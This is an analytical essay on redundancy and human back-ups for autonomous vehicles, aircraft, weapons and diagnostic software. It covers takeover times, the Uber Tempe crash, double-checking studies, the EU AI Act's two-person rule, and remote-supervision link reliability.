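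The human back-up can suffer a common-cause failure, in which a single event makes many cars need help at once. If 1,000 cars each need help 1% of the time, independently, about ten need it at any moment, and a team that can handle 20 at once will hardly ever fall behind. If a power cut makes one car in ten ask for help, the same team faces 100 requests. The cut can also disable the link between the cars and the team. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that cellular networks went down along with the traffic signals, and warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of cars frozen.

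An airliner in flight has to rely on what it carries, because no mechanic can reach it. Its crew can notice and respond to many faults, but loss of control can kill everyone on board and people on the ground who never agreed to any risk. It therefore needs several channels that can each keep it flying.

A loitering weapon circles over an area until it finds a target. The Israeli Harpy NG can search for enemy radar for up to nine hours with no human action after launch. It can fail dangerously even when every component works. If the enemy moves a radar next to a school during those nine hours, the weapon may attack as designed, and a spare computer with the same instructions would attack too. The useful back-up is a second way to call off the strike, or a design that aborts if the weapon loses its link to the operator. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh,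 2020) describes a similar rule in US policy of 2012, under which a weapon that cannot complete an attack as its operator intended should seek human input or break off.

Diagnostic software usually leaves the most time to correct an error but gives the least warning of one. A tumour that the software misses may do no noticeable harm for months, which leaves time for a second opinion, but a wrong all-clear looks the same as a correct one. The low-confidence alerts in Calvert's hospital example do not catch mistakes the software makes with high confidence. The better back-up is a physician who examines some cases without first seeing the software's answer. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, add that when a physician disputes the result, the correction has to take effect in the system. Otherwise the physician can detect the error but cannot correct it, and so is not a complete channel.

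No single scale of "more" or "less" redundancy fits all five technologies. A third flight computer and a second medical opinion are both back-ups, but neither can replace the other.

### Amoroso and Tamburrini's model

The most developed argument against a single standard is about human control of weapons, not redundancy. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) argues that people must always fill three roles, but that how much control they need to do so depends on the weapon and its use.

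A human "fail-safe actor" prevents a weapon's malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. Amoroso and Tamburrini grant, for the sake of argument, that weapons might one day outperform soldiers on average. These weapons would still make some disastrous mistakes that a person would easily avoid, because machines and people err in different ways. In tests designed to fool them, image classifiers have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles.

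A human who serves as an "accountability attractor" remains answerable under criminal law. If a weapon does something its commander could not have foreseen, the commander may lack the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires, and the programmers and manufacturers can point to their own limited parts in the decision. A human who serves as a "moral agency enactor" makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, because leaving those decisions to a machine would violate human dignity.

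Amoroso and Tamburrini test whether a single rule could cover these roles. Control at the planning stage alone, which the Dutch government had proposed as sufficient, may work for a fixed target known in advance, but it leaves a loitering weapon unsupervised while the situation below it changes. A ban on all autonomy would be too strict, since it would prohibit systems such as Iron Dome that shoot down incoming rockets and have drawn little objection. Requiring a supervisor with a veto over every weapon is a compromise, but attacks may become too fast for anyone to follow, and people whose only task is to override a machine tend to trust it too much.

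They therefore adapt a five-level scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. The right-hand column below follows from their definitions, although they do not discuss it.

| Level | Who selects the target and attacks | If the operator or the link is lost |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | No new attack |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses | No new attack |
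| L3 | A program selects targets and a human must approve | No new attack |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a human can veto | Attacks continue with no veto |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks, within goals set beforehand | Attacks continue |

If-then rules, called "bridge rules", match a level to each use. The "if" part covers what the mission is (defensive or offensive, against people or equipment), where it takes place (above all, whether civilians may be present) and how the weapon behaves (whether it loiters, learns or operates in a swarm). For example, L4 might be enough for a weapon that only defends against objects such as shells and works in a sufficiently structured setting. L3 could cover planned strikes on targets that people have already chosen, or attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas. Loitering, learning and swarming make a weapon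 less predictable and push the requirement towards L1 or L2. L5 is unacceptable unless the limits on time and area are so tight that humans are still clearly choosing the target. Any weapon without an internationally agreed exception gets L1 or L2 by default.

### What carries over to redundancy

The levels show where a back-up matters most, although they do not measure redundancy, since they only describe who decides while everything works. From L1 to L3, a human must act before the weapon can attack, so losing the operator prevents new attacks. At L4, the weapon can attack unless a human stops it. If the link fails, it in effect becomes an L5 weapon, perhaps without anyone noticing. An L4 weapon therefore needs either a second supervisor on a separate link or a rule that it holds fire when it loses contact.

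Holding fire can be dangerous. If Iron Dome stops working, rockets get through, so a defensive system may need redundancy that keeps it firing under supervision. For the Harpy NG, calling off the attack is usually enough. Vehicles differ in the same way, since a taxi can usually pull over after a fault but an airliner has to keep flying until it can land.

The fail-safe role applies to other technologies almost unchanged. Engineers call this diversity, with a person as the second channel. A machine can take on part of this role, as an automatic emergency stop does, but it cannot take on the accountability role because a court cannot convict it. Anyone standing in for an absent supervisor therefore needs the same authority, information and access to the controls. The third role applies less widely because some technologies, such as back-up flight computers, do not decide whether a person should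 die.

The if-then form also works well for redundancy rules. One rule for taxis might be that if a vehicle carries passengers and its route includes places where stopping is dangerous, then a second channel must be able to drive it clear.

### The case for a single minimum

Some people would prefer one requirement for all technologies. *What is the difference between "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human control"?*, a guide from a British military ethics website, presents a choice between substantial control across all applications and control that varies with the use. Roff and Moyes left open whether there is a "fundamental threshold" of human control that every technology could be tested against.

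The worry about evasion is well founded, because an if-then rule depends on facts that the operator knows best and has reasons to distort. The same missile can fall under different rules depending on its settings. Britain's Brimstone originally searched for targets by itself, but the Royal Air Force had it modified after 2007 so that a person could pick the target with a laser. An inspector looking at the missile could not tell how a crew meant to use it. Governments can also change the categories. The US directive of 2012 grades control by type of weapon and use, but lets senior officials override the grading.

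The differences between sectors do not always come from engineering either. Firlej and Taeihagh compare US policy on weapons, which required human judgment over the use of force, with federal guidance on cars, which no longer assumed a human driver. They link the contrast to fear of losing control over life and death with weapons and hope of large benefits from cars. A manufacturer might therefore get an easy category just because its industry is popular.

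A single back-up rule for all autonomous technologies is hard to write. Requiring every system to stop when control fails would bring down airliners. Requiring two channels in every system would burden warehouse robots for little gain, and two copies of the same diagnostic program would satisfy the rule without catching any wrong diagnoses. Requiring that a human always be able to intervene means little where harm follows within a second. A rule can also be so blunt that nobody adopts it. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect some of the states that resist a human-control requirement to soften their opposition if they can negotiate exceptions for defensive systems.

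Requiring the highest level of back-up for any unlisted technology deals with evasion better than a uniform rule does, because anyone who wants a lower level must get it agreed in advance. Ordinary machinery has a milder version of this system. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, notes that designers can work out the required level from the risk unless a standard for that product already specifies it. Where such a standard exists, an inspector can look up the level without re-arguing the risk. For civilian technology, however, a strict default would be expensive, because every harmless new robot would need airliner-grade back-ups until somebody approved an exception.

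One minimum requirement fits all five systems: no single failure may leave people in danger with no person or system able to act. It is clear, and it would rule out the hospital's arrangement, in which no one steps in when a physician misses an alert. But it is far too weak for an airliner, as the DC-10 that lost three hydraulic systems to one explosion showed. Requirements above the minimum therefore still have to differ between technologies.

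## People as the back-up

A designer can satisfy almost any minimum requirement on paper by naming a person who will act when the machine fails. Whether that person makes the system safer depends on how quickly people can take over, how often they fail to do so in time, and how much a second person helps. Most of the measurements come from cars, because manufacturers want to let drivers look away from the road but still have them take over when necessary.

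### How long a driver takes

A driver who takes over from a car has to notice a warning or hazard, understand it, choose a response, get hands and feet back to the controls, and steer or brake. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants, that measured the time from the start of the warning or hazard to the moment the driver intervened. Nearly all used simulators, and only five used real cars.

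The experiments tested drivers under 520 conditions, and the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. The averages for each condition ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. This standard deviation measures only the variation between conditions, and individual drivers vary more. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that some participants may have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that the drivers who crash are the outliers.

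Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment to estimate what makes drivers slower or faster. An asterisk marks results from five or fewer studies.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 s slower |
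| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 s slower |
| Watching or reading something with hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| A request to take over, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| Second takeover in the experiment | 1.00 s faster |
| A sound or vibration instead of a purely visual warning* | 1.41 s faster |

Liang's (2025) summary of the research is that drivers given more time generally take over more slowly but better. They use the extra seconds to look around. In one experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. A short takeover time is therefore a poor measure of safety. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane has taken over quickly but badly, and the meta-analysis did not measure takeover quality.

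Drivers were a second faster at taking over when they had already done so once in the same experiment. If a car on the road needs its driver to take over only once every few months, the driver will almost always be closer to the first-time condition and so benefit less from practice. Better automation makes this problem worse because it makes takeovers rarer.

Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most to a safety calculation. Zhang and colleagues found that the average and the spread of drivers' times rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow the typical driver also tend to produce more very slow ones. Drivers holding a device averaged 3.6 seconds. If their times have a standard deviation of half that and follow a log-normal curve, which is stretched out on the slow side, about one driver in 120 would take longer than ten seconds. On those assumptions,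 a designer who needs a back-up that fails only once in 10,000 times could not rely on such drivers, even though their average is well under ten seconds.

### What the rules for lane-keeping systems allow

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself in its lane at up to 130 km/h. The system may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. While it is on, the driver may use the car's built-in screens for other things but must remain available.

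When the system meets a situation it cannot handle, it issues a "transition demand" asking the driver to take over, switches off the entertainment and keeps driving. The warning has to escalate within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car slows down, turns on its hazard lights and stops. This "minimum risk manoeuvre" may not normally begin until at least ten seconds after the demand.

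Ten seconds is almost four times the average takeover time. It is also consistent with two older literature reviews that Zhang and colleagues describe. One concluded that ten seconds was adequate, and the other that anything under seven was too short for a fully distracted driver. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's limit for an ordinary minimum risk manoeuvre, it needs another nine seconds and 160 metres to stop. The car must therefore be able to drive itself for more than half a kilometre after it detects a problem.

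The driver backs up the machine, but if the driver is too slow to take over, as one in 120 is, the car stops itself. The stop may still be dangerous, because the regulation requires the car to stop in the safest place it can reach under the circumstances, which may be its own lane on a motorway.

A driver who has been watching a film gets the least protection from the car in what the regulation calls severe failures, such as a loss of electrical power or a fault in the brakes. The car may then begin to stop immediately and may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements, though it must still aim to hand over control safely. The regulation's approach depends on such failures being very rare.

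It also requires the car to check that the driver is available as a back-up. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car issues a transition demand. The car must also have detected at least two kinds of sign that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver who fell asleep just after giving the required signs could go 45 seconds before the car demanded a takeover.

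The car makes a further check at the handover. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car also detects that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. These checks show fairly well whether the driver has noticed and acted, but no camera can yet confirm that the driver has understood why the car issued the demand.

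### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel to supervise it. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

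| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards a phone that is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The car detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver would have the pedestrian in view |
| 1.2 | The car recognises that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second |
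| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and starts to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

Uber had programmed the one-second delay because its software raised false alarms, and braking hard for an obstacle that isn't there is dangerous. The delay was also meant to give the operator a chance to take control. But the alert came only after the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. Even in the fastest condition in the meta-analysis, people took an average of 0.69 seconds. If the crash was already unavoidable when the delay ended, the design did not allow emergency braking just to reduce the force of the impact.

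The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. To stop in time, the operator would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. In experiments with systems that need constant monitoring, drivers took an average of 2.1 seconds to take over. Even a conscientious operator might therefore have hit the pedestrian, though at a lower speed.

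Two other back-ups could have helped, and Uber had removed both. The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber switched this off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British test with a dummy pushing a bicycle also suggested that the factory system could have helped.

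Uber had also removed a human back-up. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet, which let it run more cars. According to the NTSB, a second operator could have spotted a hazard and acted, and their presence would have reminded the driver to pay attention. The remaining operator also had to look away from the road to record events on the tablet.

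Uber could detect distracted operators with a camera inside every car, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. In the roughly ten months before February 2018, these reviews caught 18 operators using phones. The operator in the Tempe crash was not among them and had received a reward for good performance. On the night of the crash, this operator was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

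According to the NTSB, people are consistently very poor at watching automation for failures, and they get worse as the failures become rarer. This reduces the benefit of making the machine more reliable. Let $p$ be the chance that the machine fails and $h$ the chance that its supervisor misses the failure, so that the system fails with probability $p \times h$. If engineers make the machine ten times more reliable but $h$ rises from 10% to 50% as a result, the risk falls by half instead of by nine-tenths. Anyone who treats $h$ as a constant will underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of five.

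When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it restored the second operator and kept Volvo's braking on. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator immediately and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds.

### Air-defence crews

Air defence crews have very little time to check a machine's output, and their check can fail whether or not the machine is right. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The crew expected an attack and interpreted the display to fit that expectation. The US Navy's investigation blamed stress and an unconscious distortion of the data.

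In March 2003, the system at an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border misclassified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's report on the loss found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have made them doubt the classification.

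Amoroso and Tamburrini's "fail-safe actor" is supposed to prevent this kind of error. The Patriot's crew sat at the controls and had the authority to hold fire, but their only detailed evidence about the target came from the system they were supposed to check.

### Flying with one pilot awake

European rules require two pilots on commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats and on all turbojets. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, which would reduce the number of pilots needed for long flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having both pilots on duty. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments.

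A sleeping pilot is a much slower back-up than a distracted driver. Pilots can already take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, after which they should wait another 20 before taking control, because people are groggy when they wake up. Under the proposals, one pilot would be alone at the controls for 120 to 150 minutes. Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes, which may be too long in an emergency.

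In one of the experiments, pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator had to wake their colleagues early. Rutten and colleagues found no effect of grogginess on how well the crews performed, though the number of participants was small. But the crews reported trouble working as a team again. The pilot who had been resting was just waking up and had been out of touch with the flight for a long time, and the other pilot had to explain the situation while handling it. The experimenters had given the crews no set procedure for this briefing, so better procedures might reduce the difficulty.

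Most pilots also found it hard to wait out the recovery period after waking. Several called a fixed period artificial and thought it especially unrealistic to expect a captain to sit back while a colleague handled a problem. A rule that keeps a groggy person away from the controls may be sound on average but still fail in an emergency, when people are most tempted to ignore it.

Two alert pilots also watch each other. If the only pilot awake has a stroke or falls asleep, nobody in the cockpit will notice, so the aircraft needs a machine that can detect this and either wake the other pilot or keep the aircraft flying safely in the meantime. Rutten and colleagues list detecting incapacity among the main challenges.

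AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports the study's conclusion that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. The agency wants more research and new technology before it can recommend flying large airliners with a single pilot. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argues more broadly that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members' jobs depend partly on the answer, and the study does not support such a general claim. The manufacturers had not given details of their planned systems to the researchers, who therefore could not judge how well those systems would work.

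Even so, the conclusion was enough to stop the change, because in European aviation a proposed arrangement must be shown to be as safe as the existing one. In Arizona, by contrast, Uber removed the second operator from its cars as an operational decision, and no authority asked for evidence that one person was enough.

### Two people by law

The European Union's AI Act contains one of the few legal rules that specify how many people must check a machine's output. Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a police watchlist. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as passport gates.

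In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the requirement does not apply where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, and police forces are among the most likely users of the technology, so the exception could matter more in practice than the requirement.

The Act's preamble adds that the two people may work for different organisations and that one of them may be the person operating the system. It also suggests that an automatic log of the two verifications may be enough. But a log shows only that two people pressed a button, not whether the second person looked at the faces or only at the first person's answer.

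Article 15(4), on redundancy in the machine, is much looser. High-risk AI systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The wording allows redundancy without requiring it, so a provider could comply with a single, very robust channel, and the article sets no figure for how robust it should be. This flexibility suits a law that covers everything from exam software to medical devices, because many of these systems would gain little from a spare computer. But it leaves Calvert's question of how much redundancy a technology needs to technical standards and the provider.

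Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as biometric identification, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A system on the market before its date is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so a police force that already uses face recognition may have more than three years left. The original proposal did not change the content of Articles 9 to 15, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's commentary.

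### Whether a second checker helps

If one person misses 10% of false matches, two people who work independently should both miss only 1%. But if the second person accepts the first one's verdict half the time, the pair misses $0.1 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1)$, or 5.5%. If each instead becomes careless because the other is there, and misses 32% of false matches, the pair misses about 10%, the same as one careful person.

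The political scientist Scott Sagan explained how this can happen in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guards at nuclear sites. Sagan argued that extra guards can backfire in three ways:

- An added element can itself cause a failure that defeats the others. Every new guard is another person who might help a thief. If one guard in a thousand would do so, a force of 20 has about a 2% chance of including at least one.
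- People shirk when they know that somebody else is responsible for the same task.
- An organisation that feels protected by its back-ups takes more risks, which can cancel the protection.

Uber's test programme had something close to the last two problems. Its engineers let the car withhold emergency braking because a human operator was there to intervene. The operator was watching television because the car was driving, so nobody was in control for the last few seconds before the crash.

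In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq relied on each other in the same way. The lead pilot mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman replied only that there were two helicopters in sight. The lead pilot took this as confirmation, and the wingman took the lead's identification as settled, despite commanding the lead pilot's squadron. They shot both helicopters down, killing 26 people. Scott Snook's study of the case, *Friendly Fire* (2000), also describes a radar aircraft full of controllers who were supposed to track the helicopters but did not intervene.

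Experiments suggest that such cases are not isolated. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues gave people a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong advice or failed to report a problem. Crews of two were no better than individuals at catching the aid's errors. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Late in the task, people who believed that a robot had already inspected the boards found 3.3 of five defects on average, compared with 4.2 for people who worked alone. They seemed to examine the boards just as thoroughly as the others, which suggests that a supervisor could not have spotted the problem by watching their eyes.

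Hospitals have relied on double-checking for decades, with mixed results. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses of medicine to children in an Australian hospital. Where the hospital's policy required a second nurse to check the dose, only about 1% of the checks were independent. In almost all the others, the first nurse told the second what the answer should be. The required checks had no clear association with fewer errors. Because hardly any checks were independent, the study does not show that independent checks fail. It suggests that when a law requires two people, they will usually confer rather than check independently.

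### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening offers evidence in favour of a second checker, because two radiologists routinely read each mammogram in much of Europe. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden compared this practice with screening by radiologists supported by AI software. *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening with the software detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The share of missed cancers was thus about a quarter lower with the software, with no increase in false alarms.

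The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for the riskier examinations the software also marked suspicious areas on the images. Most women in this group therefore had one human reader instead of two, and an interim analysis found that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

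This result suggests that adding people does not always add safety. A person and a machine tend to make different mistakes, so the pair can catch more than two people with the same training. The method also focuses the second radiologist's time on the women most likely to have cancer, instead of spreading it evenly over everyone screened. The trial cannot separate these effects because the score, the marks and the number of readers changed together.

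The arrangement has a common-cause weakness because one software error can weaken both human checks. If the software gives a cancer a low score, the mammogram gets no second reader, and the remaining radiologist has a reason to be less careful. For the women in the trial, the gains evidently outweighed this weakness. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include many that the screening missed, were 12% less common in the group with the software, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. A hospital with different scanners or a different population would still need to have two radiologists read a sample of low-scoring mammograms to find out how often the score is wrong.

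### When a person counts as a channel

A person can act as a back-up only if they have enough time, the right information, the skill to respond and the authority to do so. If each of these conditions holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four hold together only 81% of the time, and the back-up fails in almost one of every five attempts. Confirming that an operator is present and awake therefore does not show that they can act as a back-up.

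The time from fault to harm has to cover the slowest takeover the system must tolerate, for example the slowest in a thousand. Designers should measure takeover times with people who do not expect to be called. If the time is too short, the machine has to stay safe without help until the person is ready, as the lane-keeping rules require for ordinary faults. A faster alarm will not fix a design like Uber's, which left the person a fifth of a second to respond.

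A person backing up a machine needs some information that the machine did not supply, or they can only repeat its mistakes. They also need to know what the machine can do. Boeing had not told the pilots of the 737 MAX that crashed in 2018 about the software that kept pushing the plane's nose down. A remote supervisor is in an even weaker position, because everything they know about the vehicle has to arrive over a communications link.

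People lose skill when a machine does the work. When they take over twice within an hour, they are one second faster the second time, but that benefit is unlikely to last a year. People who back up reliable machines therefore need regular practice at taking over, which they rarely have to do. Uber trained its operators for three weeks, partly on a closed course with motorised dummies, and then had them watch a car drive the same loop, which the operator in Tempe had completed 73 times.

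Authority means that the person can overrule the machine without asking permission or expecting punishment. The AI Act lists it alongside competence and training, but a title alone is not enough, as the squadron commander's silence over Iraq showed. If an organisation disciplines people for needless stops, they will make fewer necessary ones too. Someone who takes over from an absent supervisor needs the same powers immediately and must know that they are now responsible. Otherwise the control arrangement has a working operator but no longer meets the tracing condition.

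These four conditions make one person useful. A second person adds much only if the two are also independent, and seating them apart is not enough to ensure that. Two pilots who have both slept badly, or two nurses who read the same mistaken label, can fail together. Designers can make the second person more independent by providing a different source of information and requiring an answer before the first person's is revealed. They can also occasionally insert known errors into the work and count how many each person catches, which measures $h$ directly and keeps people alert. For a match under Article 14(5), the second verifier would compare the faces without knowing what the first had decided, and some of the matches would be false ones planted as tests.

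## Remote supervisors and the communication link

A driverless car's human back-up is usually a remote supervisor in an office, which may be in another city. Even a trained, rested and attentive supervisor may be unable to help if the link to the car is down or 20 other cars are waiting for an answer.

### Watching, advising and driving

How much the link matters depends on the supervisor's job. Someone who monitors a fleet sees where each vehicle is and whether it has reported a fault. A remote assistant informs or advises a vehicle that meets a situation it cannot manage, and can set it a new goal, but does not drive it. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), define assistants and drivers in roughly these terms.

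International terms are less settled. UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, uses both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", and the experts who drafted it did not agree on definitions. The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a proposal for the official guidance to state that both terms mean helping the vehicle with tactical decisions while it still does all the driving. If "intervention" included driving from afar, it would need a much faster and more dependable link.

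In October 2026 Britain proposed sorting the terms into four categories, which are remote termination, fleet management, assistance and driving. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Britain wants to agree on definitions first, without new requirements. Requirements might follow for what a vehicle must do when the remote support it expects does not arrive. The four categories differ most in what happens when the link fails:

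| Category | What the remote person does | What a lost link takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet management | Watches position and status | Any warning that the vehicle is in trouble, while the vehicle drives on |
| Assistance | Answers the vehicle's requests for help | The answer, so the vehicle gets stuck at the next situation it cannot manage |
| Driving | Steers and brakes | The driver, immediately |
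| Termination | Disables automated driving until someone lifts the order | The ability to give the order, or to lift it |

A lost monitoring link is the easiest to overlook, because a frozen status screen can look like an uneventful one. To detect the loss, the vehicle and the control centre usually exchange a short signal every second or so and treat a missing signal as a fault. Both ends have to check, since a vehicle that has lost its only link cannot report the loss. Until the link returns, the supervisor is still formally responsible but lacks the "ability to act" in Calvert's version of the tracing condition.

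### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a remote driver has to brake for a cyclist. The car's camera records the cyclist, a computer compresses the picture, and a modem sends it over a mobile network and then a cable to the control centre. The driver sees the picture on a screen and presses a pedal, and the command travels back to the car's brakes. Any of these elements without a backup is a single point of failure.

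| Element | Single point of failure | Possible back-up | What could defeat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One forward camera | A second camera or another kind of sensor | Mud, fog or glare |
| Transmitter | One modem | A second modem and antenna | Loss of the car's electrical power |
| Mobile network | One operator | A second operator | A shared mast, a power cut or congestion |
| Line to the centre | One cable | A cable along another route | Digging where both enter the building |
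| Control centre | One site or login server | A second site | A fault in software that both sites use |
| Supervisor | One person | A second person | More requests than both can answer |
| Command receiver | One unit that passes commands to the brakes | Separate automatic emergency braking | Loss of power to the brakes |

If each of these seven elements works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain works only 99.3% of the time and is down for about 61 hours a year. A second mobile network, even a perfect one, would prevent fewer than nine of those hours, so a company that advertises two networks may have fixed only a small part of the problem.

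### Delay and gaps in coverage

A working link can still be too slow for remote driving. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), the German transport ministry's regulation on remote driving, took effect in December 2025. It limits the total delay, or latency, to 0.2 seconds unless the car slows down. This total includes "glass-to-glass" latency, from the moment the camera records an image to the moment the full image appears on the driver's screen, and command latency, from the driver's controls to the car's steering or brakes.

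At 80 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels 4.4 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the total latency $L$ rises above that limit, the remote driver has to reduce the speed from $v$ to

$$v' = v \times \frac{0.2}{L}$$

so that the car still covers no more than 4.4 metres before the driver's command can take effect. At a latency of 0.25 seconds, the new limit is 64 km/h. If the delay persists after the car has slowed down, the system repeats the calculation from the new speed, which gives 51 km/h and then 41. A slight but lasting delay can therefore bring the car almost to a standstill.

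The limit does not include the driver's reaction time, which is usually much longer. A remote assistant may need several seconds to understand the scene, so an extra tenth of a second of delay on the link matters less than whether anyone is free to answer.

Gaps in coverage are easier to plan for than breakdowns because they stay in the same place. A car at 50 km/h crosses a 300-metre gap in 22 seconds. The gap is usually harmless if the supervisor is only monitoring the car, and it matters to a remote assistant only if the car needs advice there. But a remotely driven car has to stop when it loses its driver, and it may stop inside the gap, where nobody can restart it remotely. The German regulation allows remote driving to resume only after someone has identified and removed the cause of the stop. Alternatively, a person can drive the car from inside. An operator is therefore better off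 mapping the gaps and keeping remotely driven cars away from them.

### Duplicate networks and control centres

If each of two mobile networks is unavailable 1% of the time, a car that relies on one network is without a link for about 88 hours a year. A car that can use both is without a link for less than one hour a year if the networks fail independently. If 10% of failures have a shared cause, the beta-factor formula gives an unavailability of $0.001 + 0.009^2$, or about nine and a half hours a year. The second network is still well worth having, but it helps least in a disaster like the San Francisco power cut, which also took down cellular networks.

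A second control centre protects against a fire or a power cut at the first, but only if it has enough free staff. Two centres that are each 80% busy cannot cover for each other, because the remaining centre would have 160% of the work it can handle. Each has to stay below 50%, or below about 67% if there are three centres. The cars also need a clear rule about which centre's commands to obey during the changeover, or two people could send conflicting commands to the same car.

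Security measures can create another shared weakness. The German regulation requires the car and control station to identify each other with electronic certificates, which helps prevent an intruder from using the link to drive the car. But if the company lets the certificates for a whole fleet expire at the same time, every car will refuse the connection, even if it can reach several networks and control centres.

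Some back-ups do not depend on the link. In Germany, a remotely driven car must have an emergency switch that passengers can use to make the car stop itself. The car must also have automatic emergency braking that is functionally different from the system that stops it after a lost link. This is a legal requirement for diversity, although the word does not appear in the regulation.

### How many cars one supervisor can serve

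Suppose that one supervisor serves 20 cars. Each car asks for help once every two hours on average, at random moments, and each request takes one minute. The supervisor is busy for ten minutes in every hour, so a car has a five-in-six chance of an immediate answer. When requests arrive independently and each takes the same time $m$, the average wait is

$$W = \frac{\rho\,m}{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the time that the supervisor is busy. For 20 cars, $\rho$ is one-sixth and the average wait is six seconds.

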